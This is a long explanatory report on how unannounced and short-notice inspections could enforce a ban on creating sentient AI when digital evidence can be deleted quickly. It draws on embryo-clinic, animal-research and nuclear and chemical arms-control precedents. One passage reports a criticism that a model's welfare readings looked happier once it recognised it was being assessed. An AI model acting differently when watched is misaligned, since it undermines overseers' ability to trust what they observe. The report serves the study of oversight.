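# Unannounced and short-notice inspection when digital evidence can be altered or deleted

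## Notice periods and the evidence an AI inspector would look for

In an unannounced inspection, officials visit an organisation without telling it beforehand. Regulators use such visits in fertility clinics, animal laboratories and nuclear plants, largely because people who expect an inspector tidy up first. Whether surprise prevents this depends on two lengths of time. The notice period runs from when the inspected party learns of a visit to when inspectors gain access to the evidence. The concealment time is how long the party needs to remove, alter or disguise a given piece of evidence. Unless the notice period is shorter than the concealment time, the evidence may be gone when inspectors reach it.

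AI developers are hard to inspect because most of the evidence an inspector would want is in computer files, which staff can delete or move within minutes, perhaps before the inspectors have signed in at reception. Some philosophers and campaigners want to ban the creation of sentient AI, meaning AI that could feel pleasure or suffer, and someone would have to check that developers obeyed the ban.

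### Proposals to ban sentient AI

In the best-known proposal, *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. He argued that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might one day outnumber people, and some of them might suffer. Without a good theory of consciousness, nobody can calculate that risk, and he considered it wrong to run incalculable risks of such a size. He paired the ban with a research programme whose results could end it early or extend it past 2050. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) calls this kind of proposal the "Avoidance Strategy" and notes that the case differs from animal welfare because the animals already exist, whereas nobody has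 to make conscious machines.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the argument for a moratorium as resting on a category error. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) includes the objection that a moratorium might drive the work underground, which would make inspection both more necessary and more difficult. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists questions Metzinger left open, including when the ban should start and how to define its scope. Scope matters most to an inspector, who can't look for a breach until the rules define one. Narrower rules might be easier to check, and *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests that well-chosen prohibitions could capture most of the benefits of a moratorium.

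No legislature appears to have taken up a bill against creating sentient AI, though the idea has public support. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 57.7% of US respondents supported a ban in 2021, and significantly more did in 2023. The closest bill is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026. It would prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a federal agency would monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of forbidden ones. Their summary does not mention sentience, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has more than 900 individual signatories, is closer in substance. It opposes designing AI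 systems so that they "deserve personhood", but it has no legal force, and personhood is not the same as sentience.

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, who directs a group called The Harder Problem, counted at least nine US state legislatures with bills or laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among the states that have enacted such laws. These measures don't forbid building a sentient system, and a state that has declared AI non-sentient by law has little reason to hire inspectors to look for sentience.

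No inspectorate for sentient AI appears to exist today. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on their readiness for the question of AI sentience and rated none above "Partially Prepared"; the UK scored highest, with 49 out of 100. Language models drafted the scores and people reviewed them, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a working inspectorate would have been hard to miss. Existing checks are voluntary. The AI company Anthropic assesses the welfare of its own models, and Will, Mitch and colleagues, in the Digital Minds Newsletter of June 2026, describe one assessment that included an outside review by the research group Eleos. They also report a criticism from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that readings from inside one model looked markedly happier once the model had recognised that the welfare team was asking. If Mowshowitz is right, inspectors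 would need to keep a visit secret from the model as well as the staff.

People who think about enforcement tend to borrow from the law on animals and embryos. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) looks to animals because nobody can directly observe the inner experience of either animals or AI, so the law has to act on a realistic possibility. That reasoning informed the UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, but the committee set up by the Act scrutinises government policy rather than visiting laboratories. The rules for animal facilities and embryo research are closer precedents for inspection. Embryo law fits particularly well because it governs what people may create and keep in a laboratory while the moral status of what they create remains in dispute. The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) enforces it through licences, which it can vary, suspend or revoke after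 an inspection, according to HFEA's *How we regulate*.

### Three kinds of visit

Inspectors give weeks of notice for an announced visit, between a few hours and about two weeks for a short-notice visit, and none for an unannounced visit. The HFEA uses all three, depending on the situation. The meaning of "short notice" varies between regimes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses the term when it gives less notice than its standard agreement requires, and for most facilities the agreement requires only a week.

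Even an unannounced visit has a notice period. It starts when the receptionist rings upstairs and continues while the inspectors show their papers, wait for a company lawyer, walk to the right room and get somebody to log them in. Suppose this takes forty minutes. Moving surplus animals out of an overcrowded room might take longer, and inventing a plausible year of treatment records certainly would, but deleting a folder would take less. An unannounced visit can therefore secure some evidence and still leave staff enough time to destroy other evidence.

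Concealment time should also include the time needed to hide the concealment. If an engineer deletes a file in ten seconds but the deletion is recorded on a server the engineer can't alter, the engineer has concealed little.

An inspection that finds no forbidden model is informative only if the developer would not have had time to remove one. If inspectors do find a forbidden model, it is evidence of a breach however much warning the developer had.

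A site may be able to guess when an inspection is coming even if nobody announces it. UK law requires an inspection of every clinic and embryo research centre every two years, so a clinic last inspected 23 months ago can expect another visit soon. The HFEA also inspects more often after an incident or complaint, which the clinic usually knows about. Inspectors could instead choose a date at random and announce it a month ahead, which would give the site time to prepare even though it could not have predicted the date. The IAEA defines an unannounced inspection as one without advance notice, a random inspection as one on a randomly chosen date, and a "short notice random inspection" as one with both little warning and a random date.

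*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to time an outside review of an AI developer: at the developer's discretion, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced at the evaluator's discretion. A developer could foresee the first three, and could also foresee the fourth if the evaluators always came in the week after a big model release.

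### Three kinds of evidence

Inspectors look for conditions on the day, records of the past, and traces that survive a clean-up. The IAEA's list of permitted activities for one type of visit includes an example of each: visual observation, examination of records, and environmental sampling, which can detect tiny particles of nuclear material long after someone has moved the material. The table gives examples from the three settings.

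| Setting | Condition on the day | Record of the past | Trace that survives clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo clinic | A mislabelled dish in an incubator | A patient's signed consent to store embryos | The patient's own account of the treatment |
| Animal house | A crowded cage | A register of treatments and deaths | A healed injury on an animal |
| AI developer | A training job running on the chips | A log of a training run that has ended | A supplier's invoice for the computing time |

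Surprise matters most when inspectors want to see conditions on the day, because people can tidy those up beforehand. But the inspectors also have to arrive while the condition lasts. If they visit on one random day a year, their chance of arriving during a three-week training run is 21 in 365, or about 6%. They depend on records and traces to learn what happened on the other days.

Records stay available for longer, but the inspected party usually writes and stores them, so their reliability depends on how hard they are to change. Inspectors would have to use records to apply Metzinger's wording, which covers research that aims at consciousness or knowingly risks it. Examining the chips would not show what researchers intended or knew, so inspectors would need design documents, messages and interviews.

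Traces held by another organisation are the most robust of the three kinds of evidence, because how long the developer needs to conceal them depends on that organisation's cooperation. However, traces tend to be vague. For example, an invoice shows that a company paid for a lot of computing, but not what the company used it for.

### What a training run leaves behind

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. The weights start out more or less random. During training, thousands of specialised chips in a data centre run the program on successive batches of examples, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. A large run can last weeks or months.

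A model's weights, the product of its training, are the most direct proof that a forbidden model exists, because an inspector who has them can count them, run the model and test it. On their own, they don't show who trained the model, when or why. Testing also wouldn't settle whether the model is sentient; Will and colleagues report the philosopher David Chalmers's view that no available test can do that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists making sure that evaluators have the correct model among the main difficulties, since a developer could hand over a harmless one.

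A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training, often with the data needed to resume. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. A series of them shows that a run took place and how far it got. With the code and training data, a verifier could also restart from one checkpoint and see whether the next one comes out as expected. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running part of a declared workload in this way, but they call the data centre it needs, one that both sides trust with the developer's secrets, "a tall order". A missing checkpoint proves little, because the files are big and developers delete old ones to save space.

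Logs are time-ordered records that a computer system writes as it runs. In a training run they can show which chips worked on the job, when it started and stopped, and which account launched it. They also make possible what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained, so a banned run that needs a million chip-hours cannot have happened entirely there. It could still have been split across five such data centres, and Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread training over many sites. A more basic problem for a sentience ban is that compute accounting checks the size of a run, and nobody knows what size, if any, would produce a sentient system. The law would have to name a size or some other measurable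 stand-in.

A code repository is a shared store for a program's source code that keeps earlier versions and records who made each change and when. Inspectors would naturally look there for a forbidden design. If a ban named the architecture in global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to specialised processors sharing information through a common workspace, inspectors could check the code for it. However, Rost notes that some existing systems already have something similar, so judging by design alone might cover too many systems. The notes that programmers attach to their changes could help inspectors judge intent.

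Any of these files may be in cloud storage, on computers that another company owns and the developer reaches over a network. An inspector at the developer's office may then be hundreds of miles from the evidence, and an employee with a laptop can delete it from anywhere. However, the cloud company keeps its own records of use and payment, which is an advantage for the inspector.

Other evidence lies further outside the developer's control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists documents from data-centre suppliers and satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones, as ways to find hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and a developer cannot easily erase what people remember. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious scheme, in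 which security devices attached to AI chips would produce verifiable records of the computing, data and number of parameters in each training run. Inspectors could then try to match every publicly available model to a recorded run, and a model without a match would suggest hidden training. The scheme would miss an unreleased model trained in a data centre without the devices.

In-person visits are the part of an inspection regime that needs the least new development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic or surprise inspections of data centres as deployable now. The same paper cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. The top level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception, and the scheme's authors consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could already count the chips in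 a data centre, but establishing what those chips computed last month is much harder.

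## How embryo clinics and animal facilities are inspected

### The embryo regulator's cycle

A UK fertility clinic usually holds its licence for up to four years. The HFEA carries out an announced full inspection before renewing the licence. Between renewals it makes an interim visit, which covers fewer topics and is normally unannounced. This visit keeps the HFEA within the two-year limit between inspections set by the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*.

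HFEA's *State of the fertility sector 2021/22* (2022) reports 105 inspections that year: 52 renewals, 38 interim inspections, 4 initial ones and 11 additional ones where inspectors had significant concerns. About half were announced renewals, although the HFEA favours surprise interim visits. The pandemic had pushed many visits into that year, so the mix may not be typical. In 2025–26 the HFEA carried out 92 inspections among 136 active clinics and research establishments, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026).

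The HFEA tells clinics it wants to see each one "as it operates on a normal day". Inspectors watch staff at work in the clinical and laboratory areas, talk to patients and may check a few patient records. In 33 interim inspections during 2020, they most often found fault with medicines management (17 cases), premises and facilities (15) and quality management systems (10). A clinic that knew inspectors were coming could fix many problems with medicines or premises in a few days.

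Some clinics get two weeks' notice instead. HFEA's *Inspection strategy* gives the examples of smaller clinics and those that open only on particular days, where inspectors who arrived unannounced might find nobody treating patients. Notice also gives these clinics time to prepare, so the HFEA accepts a less candid view of them in order to see them at work. The clinic's inspection team decides whether to give notice, as HFEA (2025) explained in a newsletter. The HFEA added that inspectors may hold a video meeting after an unannounced visit if an important member of staff was away. This lets them choose a date without giving the visit away by asking who will be in.

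The HFEA also uses unannounced inspections when it has concerns about a clinic. Its *State of the fertility sector 2023/24* lists them alongside closer contact and extra site visits.

In 2021/22 inspectors completed 16 of the 105 inspections without visiting the site, partly because they skipped the on-site stage of interim inspections at clinics they judged to be low-risk. These remote inspections probably surprised no one, since somebody at the clinic has to send the documents or join the call.

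### What the paperwork gives away

Since the pandemic, inspectors have read a clinic's documents before they visit, which the HFEA calls a desk-based assessment. They ask for the documents about 12 weeks before the inspection and usually give the clinic four weeks to send them, which leaves eight weeks to read them and ask for more. On site, the inspectors concentrate on their remaining concerns and on what they can't check remotely.

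This timetable does no harm before a renewal inspection, since the clinic knows about the visit anyway. But the HFEA also publishes a list of documents it requests for interim inspections, and HFEA (2026) confirmed in a newsletter that these inspections also begin with a desk review. If inspectors keep to the same timetable, a clinic that receives the request can expect an "unannounced" visit in roughly three months, although it won't know the day.

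A clinic knows the likely inspection topics because the HFEA publishes them. The new themes for 2026 are consent to storage and to legal parenthood, the import and export of eggs, sperm and embryos, and clinics' use of AI. Inspectors can go beyond the published themes if a clinic's history gives them reason to.

A clinic given three months' notice of an inspection could retrain staff, rewrite procedures and chase missing consent forms. The HFEA would have little reason to object, because it wants clinics to be safe and fixing these faults makes them safer. The same notice would make it harder to enforce a ban on creating something. A developer that had built a forbidden model could delete it before the inspector arrived, destroying the evidence that it had broken the ban.

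The desk review also helps inspectors. The documents a clinic sends in commit it to an account of what it does, which inspectors can compare with patient records and with what they see in the laboratory. A clinic that altered a record after sending a copy would risk a mismatch. The HFEA warns that failing to supply the documents may breach both the Act and the clinic's licence, and in a later reminder it added that clinics should already have them to hand.

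The HFEA could make the request less revealing by asking every clinic for the same documents on the same date each year. But some clinics would not be inspected until many months later, when their documents would be out of date.

### Powers to demand, enter, search and seize

HFEA inspectors get their powers from Schedule 3B of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, which Parliament added with effect from October 2009. They can require anyone who must keep records under the Act to produce them, and can take copies. If the records are electronic, inspectors can require a readable version. They can use this power without being at the clinic, so it also supports the desk review.

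An inspector may enter licensed premises "at any reasonable time". The Schedule sets no notice period, so inspectors need no special permission to arrive unannounced. They can bring other people and equipment, examine the equipment they find, copy records and watch the licensed work. They can also require people to help with anything those people control, so a technician who knew the password to a patient database would presumably have to open it.

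During an inspection, inspectors from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) can seize anything on the premises that they reasonably believe the HFEA may need for a licensing decision. They can keep it for as long as the HFEA needs it, and can take steps to preserve it or stop anyone interfering with it. The power to preserve might be the most useful for digital evidence, because an inspector could guard a computer first and decide later whether to take it, but inspectors have this power only once they are inside the premises.

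Inspectors need a warrant to search unlicensed premises or to enter any premises by force. A justice of the peace can issue one if sworn evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or is committing an offence there. The inspectors must also have a practical reason for needing it, such as that the building is empty, that the occupier knows they are applying for a warrant and is likely to refuse entry, or that giving notice "would defeat the object of entry". With a warrant, they can bring police officers and force their way in. They can come at an unreasonable hour if waiting for a reasonable one might frustrate the search. The warrant lasts 31 days, so they have some freedom to choose when to enter.

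Anyone who intentionally obstructs an inspector, or who without a reasonable excuse refuses to produce records or give help, commits an offence punishable by a fine.

The Schedule fits a clinic better than it would fit an AI developer. Inspectors can demand only the records that the Act obliges a clinic to keep, so a similar power over AI developers would cover only the records listed in the new law. For everything else, inspectors can seize things "on the premises" and copy records they find there. It is unclear from the Schedule whether a file on a distant server counts as being on the premises when a computer in the building can open it. This ambiguity matters little at a clinic, where the embryos are stored on site, but it might affect most of the evidence at an AI developer.

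### Animal research in the UK

A different body, the Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU), regulates animal research in England, Scotland and Wales. It issues separate licences for the researcher, the project and the place. At the end of 2024 it regulated 134 establishments, and its compliance team had the equivalent of four full-time inspectors.

In 2021 ASRU began to replace its inspections with what it calls audits, and it stopped assigning inspectors to particular establishments. An audit usually takes a day and is largely a check on whether the establishment has good systems for following the rules. ASRU's annual report for 2024 describes audits as monitoring and education rather than primarily enforcement.

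ASRU audited 68 establishments in 2024, and 10 of the audits were unannounced. If it chose ten establishments at random every year, each would wait about 13 years on average between unannounced audits. In practice, ASRU plans its audits by risk, so establishments with bad records should expect more attention than those with good ones.

In the same year, ASRU confirmed and closed 146 cases of rule-breaking at 45 establishments. Very few had been discovered during an audit.

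| How ASRU learned of the breach | Cases |
|---|---|
| The establishment reported a possible breach | 101 |
| A compulsory report from a project licence holder | 36 |
| An audit | 4 |
| ASRU's own licensing team | 3 |
| Other routes | 2 |

A standard condition in every project licence requires researchers to tell ASRU as soon as possible if they have exceeded, or have probably exceeded, the permitted level of suffering or another limit in the licence. ASRU received 2,466 of these compulsory reports in 2024, and only a small fraction led to a confirmed breach.

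The figures in the table don't show that audits find almost nothing or that surprise makes no difference. The totals don't separate announced audits from unannounced ones, and four cases would be too few to compare anyway. If one case came from the 10 unannounced audits and three from the other 58, unannounced audits would look about twice as productive. If a single case moved from one group to the other, they would either look about six times as productive or seem to find nothing. Some of the four may also have come from audits in earlier years, since ASRU counts cases in the year it closes them.

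A more serious problem is that people report only the breaches they notice and are willing to admit. A researcher who carried out an unauthorised experiment and hid it would not appear in the table unless somebody else found out. The 101 self-reports may mean that British laboratories are honest, or that ASRU has few ways of catching dishonest ones.

Audits might also prompt some of the self-reports. ASRU considers whether anyone was dishonest or tried to evade responsibility when deciding how to respond to a breach, so a laboratory that expects to be caught has a reason to report itself. Self-reporting also seems to lead to little punishment, since 110 of the 146 cases ended with only advice from an inspector. These figures don't show how many laboratories would have kept quiet without audits.

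The kind of breach also matters. In 83 of the cases, the laboratory lacked a permission or failed to follow one, such as by carrying out more procedures than the project licence allowed. An auditor would usually have to find this in the records, where a few days' warning might or might not help the laboratory. The other 63 cases involved poor care, including nine in which staff failed to provide food or water. An inspector could see that in the cage, but only on the right day, and a weekday visit won't show what happened at the weekend. ASRU recommends enough staff for proper daily checks, "especially at weekends".

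### Routine surprise in the United States

American inspectors make much more use of unannounced visits. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), enforces the Animal Welfare Act of 1966. According to APHIS's *AWA Inspection and Annual Reports*, its inspectors make routine unannounced visits to everyone licensed or registered under the Act. At least once a year, they visit each research facility that uses regulated animals and look at its buildings, records, veterinary care and handling of animals. They also make focused inspections after complaints from the public.

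A laboratory under this system can therefore expect a surprise visit every year, whereas a British one may go a decade without one. But the American rules cover fewer animals. APHIS (2016) notes that the Act excludes cold-blooded animals and farm animals used for agriculture. It also excludes rats and mice bred for research. Mice and rats made up 97% of the 22,204 animals in the British cases of 2024, and most of them would probably have been outside the Act if they had been in American laboratories.

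### The barn that Santa Cruz Biotechnology didn't disclose

Santa Cruz Biotechnology, a major supplier of antibodies to laboratories, kept thousands of goats and rabbits near San Luis Obispo, California. Antibodies are immune proteins that attach to particular molecules, so researchers use them to find and label those molecules. The company injected the animals with a protein, waited for their immune systems to respond and collected the antibodies from their blood.

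APHIS inspectors made many unannounced visits to Santa Cruz Biotechnology and found many problems. The USDA filed three formal complaints. The last, *In re Santa Cruz Biotechnology, Inc* (2015), alleged, among other things, that on 7 July 2015 staff took a break and left seven rabbits for over half an hour in cages stacked on a cart and too small for normal movement. The inspectors probably would not have seen this if they had phoned ahead.

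However, the inspectors visited only the barns they knew about. In late 2012, the APHIS inspector Marcy Rosendale, who had inspected the company since 2003, received a tip about another barn. BuzzFeed News' *Biotech Abuses Expose Holes In Federal Animal Protections* describes her testimony at a 2015 hearing. Ranch staff first said the barn was an hour away, but the drive took 15 minutes.

Rosendale's *Inspection Report* of 31 October 2012 records a herd of 841 goats about nine miles from the main barns, and an installation for collecting their blood. Twelve of the goats had significant health problems. According to the records and the company's full-time vet, none of the twelve had been treated, and the vet said the veterinary staff didn't visit the herd.

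Over several years, inspectors had asked staff, including a vet in charge of the animals' care, whether the company kept goats in that direction. Staff always said it did not. The rules required the company to tell APHIS about any additional site within ten days.

APHIS already had evidence of the barn in its files. Since May 2010 its inspectors had collected treatment records for individual goats, and some listed the animal's home as "Lake Ranch" or "H7", the old and new names of the barn. Rosendale worked out from the records that the company had been using the barn for at least two and a half years. If someone had compared the barn names in the records with the barns inspectors had visited, APHIS might have found the herd without a tip.

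More surprise visits to the main barns wouldn't have helped, because the company kept the goats somewhere no inspector ever went, so it had no need to hide them in a hurry. An AI developer could do the same with an undeclared data centre.

HFEA inspectors could face this problem too, since their routine right of entry covers only licensed premises and those of certain third parties. They need a warrant to search anywhere else, and the grounds for one are most likely to come from someone who knows the place. The HFEA investigated 13 whistleblowing allegations in 2025–26, though some fell outside its powers. At Santa Cruz the tip came from Robin Parker, a vet who had worked for the company until it fired her in 2012. Parker testified that the owner had ordered workers not to mention the barn because he thought the inspectors were "too nitpicky". The company's lawyers denied that it had mistreated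 animals but, according to BuzzFeed News, didn't address the hidden barn.

The case ended in a settlement on 19 May 2016. APHIS announced that the company had agreed to pay a $3.5 million penalty, lose its dealer's licence at the end of the year and give up its registration as a research facility. The company neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. Vergano (2016) reported in *Santa Cruz Biotech Loses License, Fined Record $3.5 Million* that no previous fine under the Act had reached $300,000.

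An inspector's findings are legally only allegations, and the accused can contest them at a hearing, according to Speaking of Research's *Santa Cruz Biotechnology and the USDA* (2016), which reprints an account by the American Physiological Society. The Santa Cruz case went on for almost four years after the first complaint, so the evidence inspectors collect on the day has to remain convincing for years.

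### What these regimes rely on

Fines alone had done little to change Santa Cruz's behaviour. It had paid $4,600 in 2005 to settle earlier allegations, and inspectors kept citing it afterwards. A government audit in 2014 found that the USDA typically cut fines by 86% from the legal maximum of $10,000 per violation. But losing its dealer's licence meant the company could no longer sell antibodies from goats and rabbits.

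Suspending a clinic's licence can also stop it from working while it fixes problems. Homerton Fertility Centre in London had an incident in the HFEA's most serious category in 2023 and had its licence suspended in March 2024, according to BioNews' *UK fertility clinics safety improves despite major incident*. The suspension lasted five months. The HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) record that a later interim inspection found nothing that needed improvement.

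Under the British regimes, a named person must also answer for each site. Every animal research establishment has a Named Person Responsible for Compliance, and every fertility clinic has a Person Responsible, who has a legal duty to make sure the clinic follows the rules. Under HFEA's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, inspectors rate the likelihood and the impact of a risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two for a score of up to 25. They can raise the score if the clinic misled them or refused them entry, or lower it if the Person Responsible was open with them. The final score guides what action they take and may affect the length of the licence they recommend.

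A law on sentient AI could copy the licence and the named person fairly directly, but the physical evidence would be harder to reproduce. Santa Cruz Biotechnology had 3,202 goats and 2,471 rabbits in July 2015, according to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. By the following February it reported having none. It had about seven months to clear the site, and could not have done so while an inspector waited at the gate.

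Embryos are much smaller than animals and easier to destroy. But if a clinic destroyed them, the tanks and incubators would remain, and the patients would know that their embryos had existed. Clinics must also report every movement of embryos to the HFEA. When an AI developer deletes a checkpoint, the computers remain too, but they look the same as before, and there may be no outsider who, like a patient, knows that the checkpoint existed.

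## How arms-control inspectors limit the time for concealment

Arms-control inspectors can rarely arrive unannounced, because they need visas and flights and the government they are inspecting controls its own borders. Most treaties therefore give the inspected country some warning. Some treaties keep the warning shorter than the time needed to conceal the most important evidence. Others allow days or weeks of delay, so inspectors have to rely on monitoring the site's exits, on traces left behind, or on seals and cameras they installed beforehand.

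### Notice in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's checks on nuclear material are called safeguards. Under the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the IAEA must give at least a week's notice of most routine inspections. The minimum is 24 hours for larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and for sealed stores of the same materials. The IAEA must also name the inspectors and the facilities and areas they will visit, so the operator learns which places to clean up before they arrive.

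The inspectors' main method is accounting. They weigh and measure the nuclear material at a plant and compare it with the amount recorded in the plant's books. An operator who had secretly removed 20 kg of plutonium would need to find another 20 kg before the inspectors arrived, perhaps by borrowing it from a different plant. Even with a week's notice, that is much harder than filling in a missing form.

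The agreement also allows the IAEA to carry out some routine inspections, chosen by random sampling, without advance notice. Two other provisions make these inspections less surprising. Where practicable, the IAEA should periodically tell the country the general periods in which it expects to carry out inspections, including unannounced ones. Routine inspectors may also go only to agreed points in a plant and to its records, so the operator knows in advance where they can go.

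Iraq showed how much this left out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, outside experts thought Iraq was at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. After the war, inspectors found a far more advanced programme than almost anyone had suspected, and David Kay, the IAEA's deputy director of inspections, told US senators that Iraq had been only 12 to 18 months away. As with the Santa Cruz barn, inspectors before the war had visited only the places they knew about.

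In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to any place on a declared nuclear site, and to other locations to take environmental samples. At the end of 2025 it was in force in 144 countries, but not in Iran, which signed it in 2003 and never brought it into force. According to IAEA guidance, inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours is enough if they are already at the site for another inspection. A plant that spent a week preparing its reactor hall for a routine visit might therefore have only two hours to prepare the storeroom next door.

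The country may have more warning than these figures suggest. If the IAEA finds an inconsistency in the country's declarations, it must let the country explain before asking for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. When the IAEA does ask for an explanation first, the country learns of the suspicion then, possibly weeks before the 24 hours begin. The request for access must also be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the activities planned.

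Inspectors who arrive unannounced may still have to wait at the gate. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear plant must not admit an IAEA inspector until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has confirmed the inspector's credentials. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* sets a two-hour limit for access in unannounced inspections. The two hours run from the announcement in the German text, but from the inspectors' arrival in the unofficial English translation. Inspectors who announced the inspection before arriving would therefore get in sooner under the German wording.

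### Why two hours is enough at an enrichment plant

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5%, and a bomb typically needs around 90%. An enrichment plant raises the percentage by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges. One centrifuge raises it only slightly, so engineers connect many into a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

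*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) models a plant in which each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium by 1.2. Eleven stages multiply it by 1.2¹¹, or about 7.4, which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel containing about 5% uranium-235.

The same machines can make uranium for bombs. In the model, feeding the 5% product through a second cascade of the same design brings it to about 34%, and a third cascade brings it to 94%. An operator could do this by re-piping a unit of ten cascades so that nine feed the tenth. A small plant with one such unit and a month's production of 5% uranium in stock could make enough for about 1.7 bombs in three days of running. The operator would first need time to change the pipes.

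Inspectors want to see the pipes in the cascade hall, but operators want to keep their centrifuge technology secret. Governments, plant operators and inspectorates worked on this problem for two and a half years in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. In March 1983 they agreed on limited-frequency unannounced access, under which operators let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of a request. Inspectors can make the request during an announced inspection or without prior notice.

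*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual frequency as 4 to 14 visits a year. Inspectors walk through the hall looking for cascades joined in series and for unreported equipment that could feed gas in or draw it off. They compare the pipes with reference photographs kept at the plant in a container sealed by both the IAEA and the national authorities. They can also measure the gas's enrichment through the pipe wall and collect uranium particles by wiping surfaces.

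Two hours is enough because the piping takes a long time to change. To hide the conversion, a crew would have to disconnect the cascades, remove the extra equipment and restore the original layout. Goldston and colleagues don't say how long this takes, but they expect the conversion to take considerably longer than the gas needs to settle at its new enrichment levels. Reversing it in two hours seems implausible. Cutting into the pipes to fit new connections also releases some uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to form uranium-bearing particles and hydrogen fluoride gas.

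Two hours is also long enough for an operator to protect its trade secrets. Durst and colleagues advise designers to provide ways of covering instrument displays that could reveal how the centrifuges run. Covering a screen takes a minute, while re-piping a cascade takes longer than an afternoon, so the same notice period suits both the operator and the inspectors. At an AI developer, the trade secrets and the evidence would often be the same files, so no notice period could allow time to protect the secrets without also allowing time to hide the evidence.

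The scheme's weakness is that inspectors visit too rarely. If an operator misused the plant for ten days and visits fell on random days of the year, the chance of at least one visit during the misuse would be about a third with 14 visits a year and about a tenth with four. An operator who escaped a visit would still have to clean up particles and explain the missing uranium, but by then might have enough material for a bomb. Goldston and colleagues estimate that a large plant with one converted unit could make enough for 17 bombs in a month.

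They therefore recommend monitors that work when no inspector is present. Devices on the main pipes can measure enrichment continuously, although an operator could evade them by declaring a unit out of service for maintenance and then converting it. To cover that case, they suggest remotely monitored seals on the openings an operator would use for re-piping, and detectors for the hydrogen fluoride that escapes when someone cuts into a pipe. An alarm would alert the IAEA when a surprise visit was worth making.

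During a surprise visit to Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023, inspectors found two cascades connected in a substantially different way from the one Iran had declared, according to Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment*. Iran was using them to make 60% enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024) adds that the IAEA found particles enriched to nearly 84% at the point where operators sample the product. A brief fluctuation can produce a few such particles, so they don't show that Iran had accumulated uranium at that level. The undeclared connection was clearer evidence, and a week's notice might have given Iran time to remove it.

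### A chemical weapons challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production and use of chemical weapons. A member country that suspects another of breaking the ban can request a challenge inspection, in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to a particular site, whether or not the suspected country has declared it. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets a deadline for each step.

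| Time, counted from the team's arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The OPCW tells the host country which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 24 hours | The host accepts the perimeter in the request or proposes another |
| Within 36 hours | The host brings the team to the perimeter, and the team starts monitoring the exits |
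| Within 108 hours | The host lets the team into the site |
| Up to 84 hours after that | The team inspects, unless the host agrees to a longer visit |

The long wait before entry leaves time for the two sides to negotiate the perimeter. If they still disagree when the team reaches the site, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, after which the host's perimeter applies. That perimeter must include the whole area in the request, so the host can't use the dispute to shrink the inspection, only to keep the inspectors further back during the negotiations.

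The host could have 120 hours (five days) between learning which site the team will inspect and letting it in. At most sites the host has already declared, the wait is shorter, about 39 hours from first notice, because the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country and can enter after a briefing of at most three hours.

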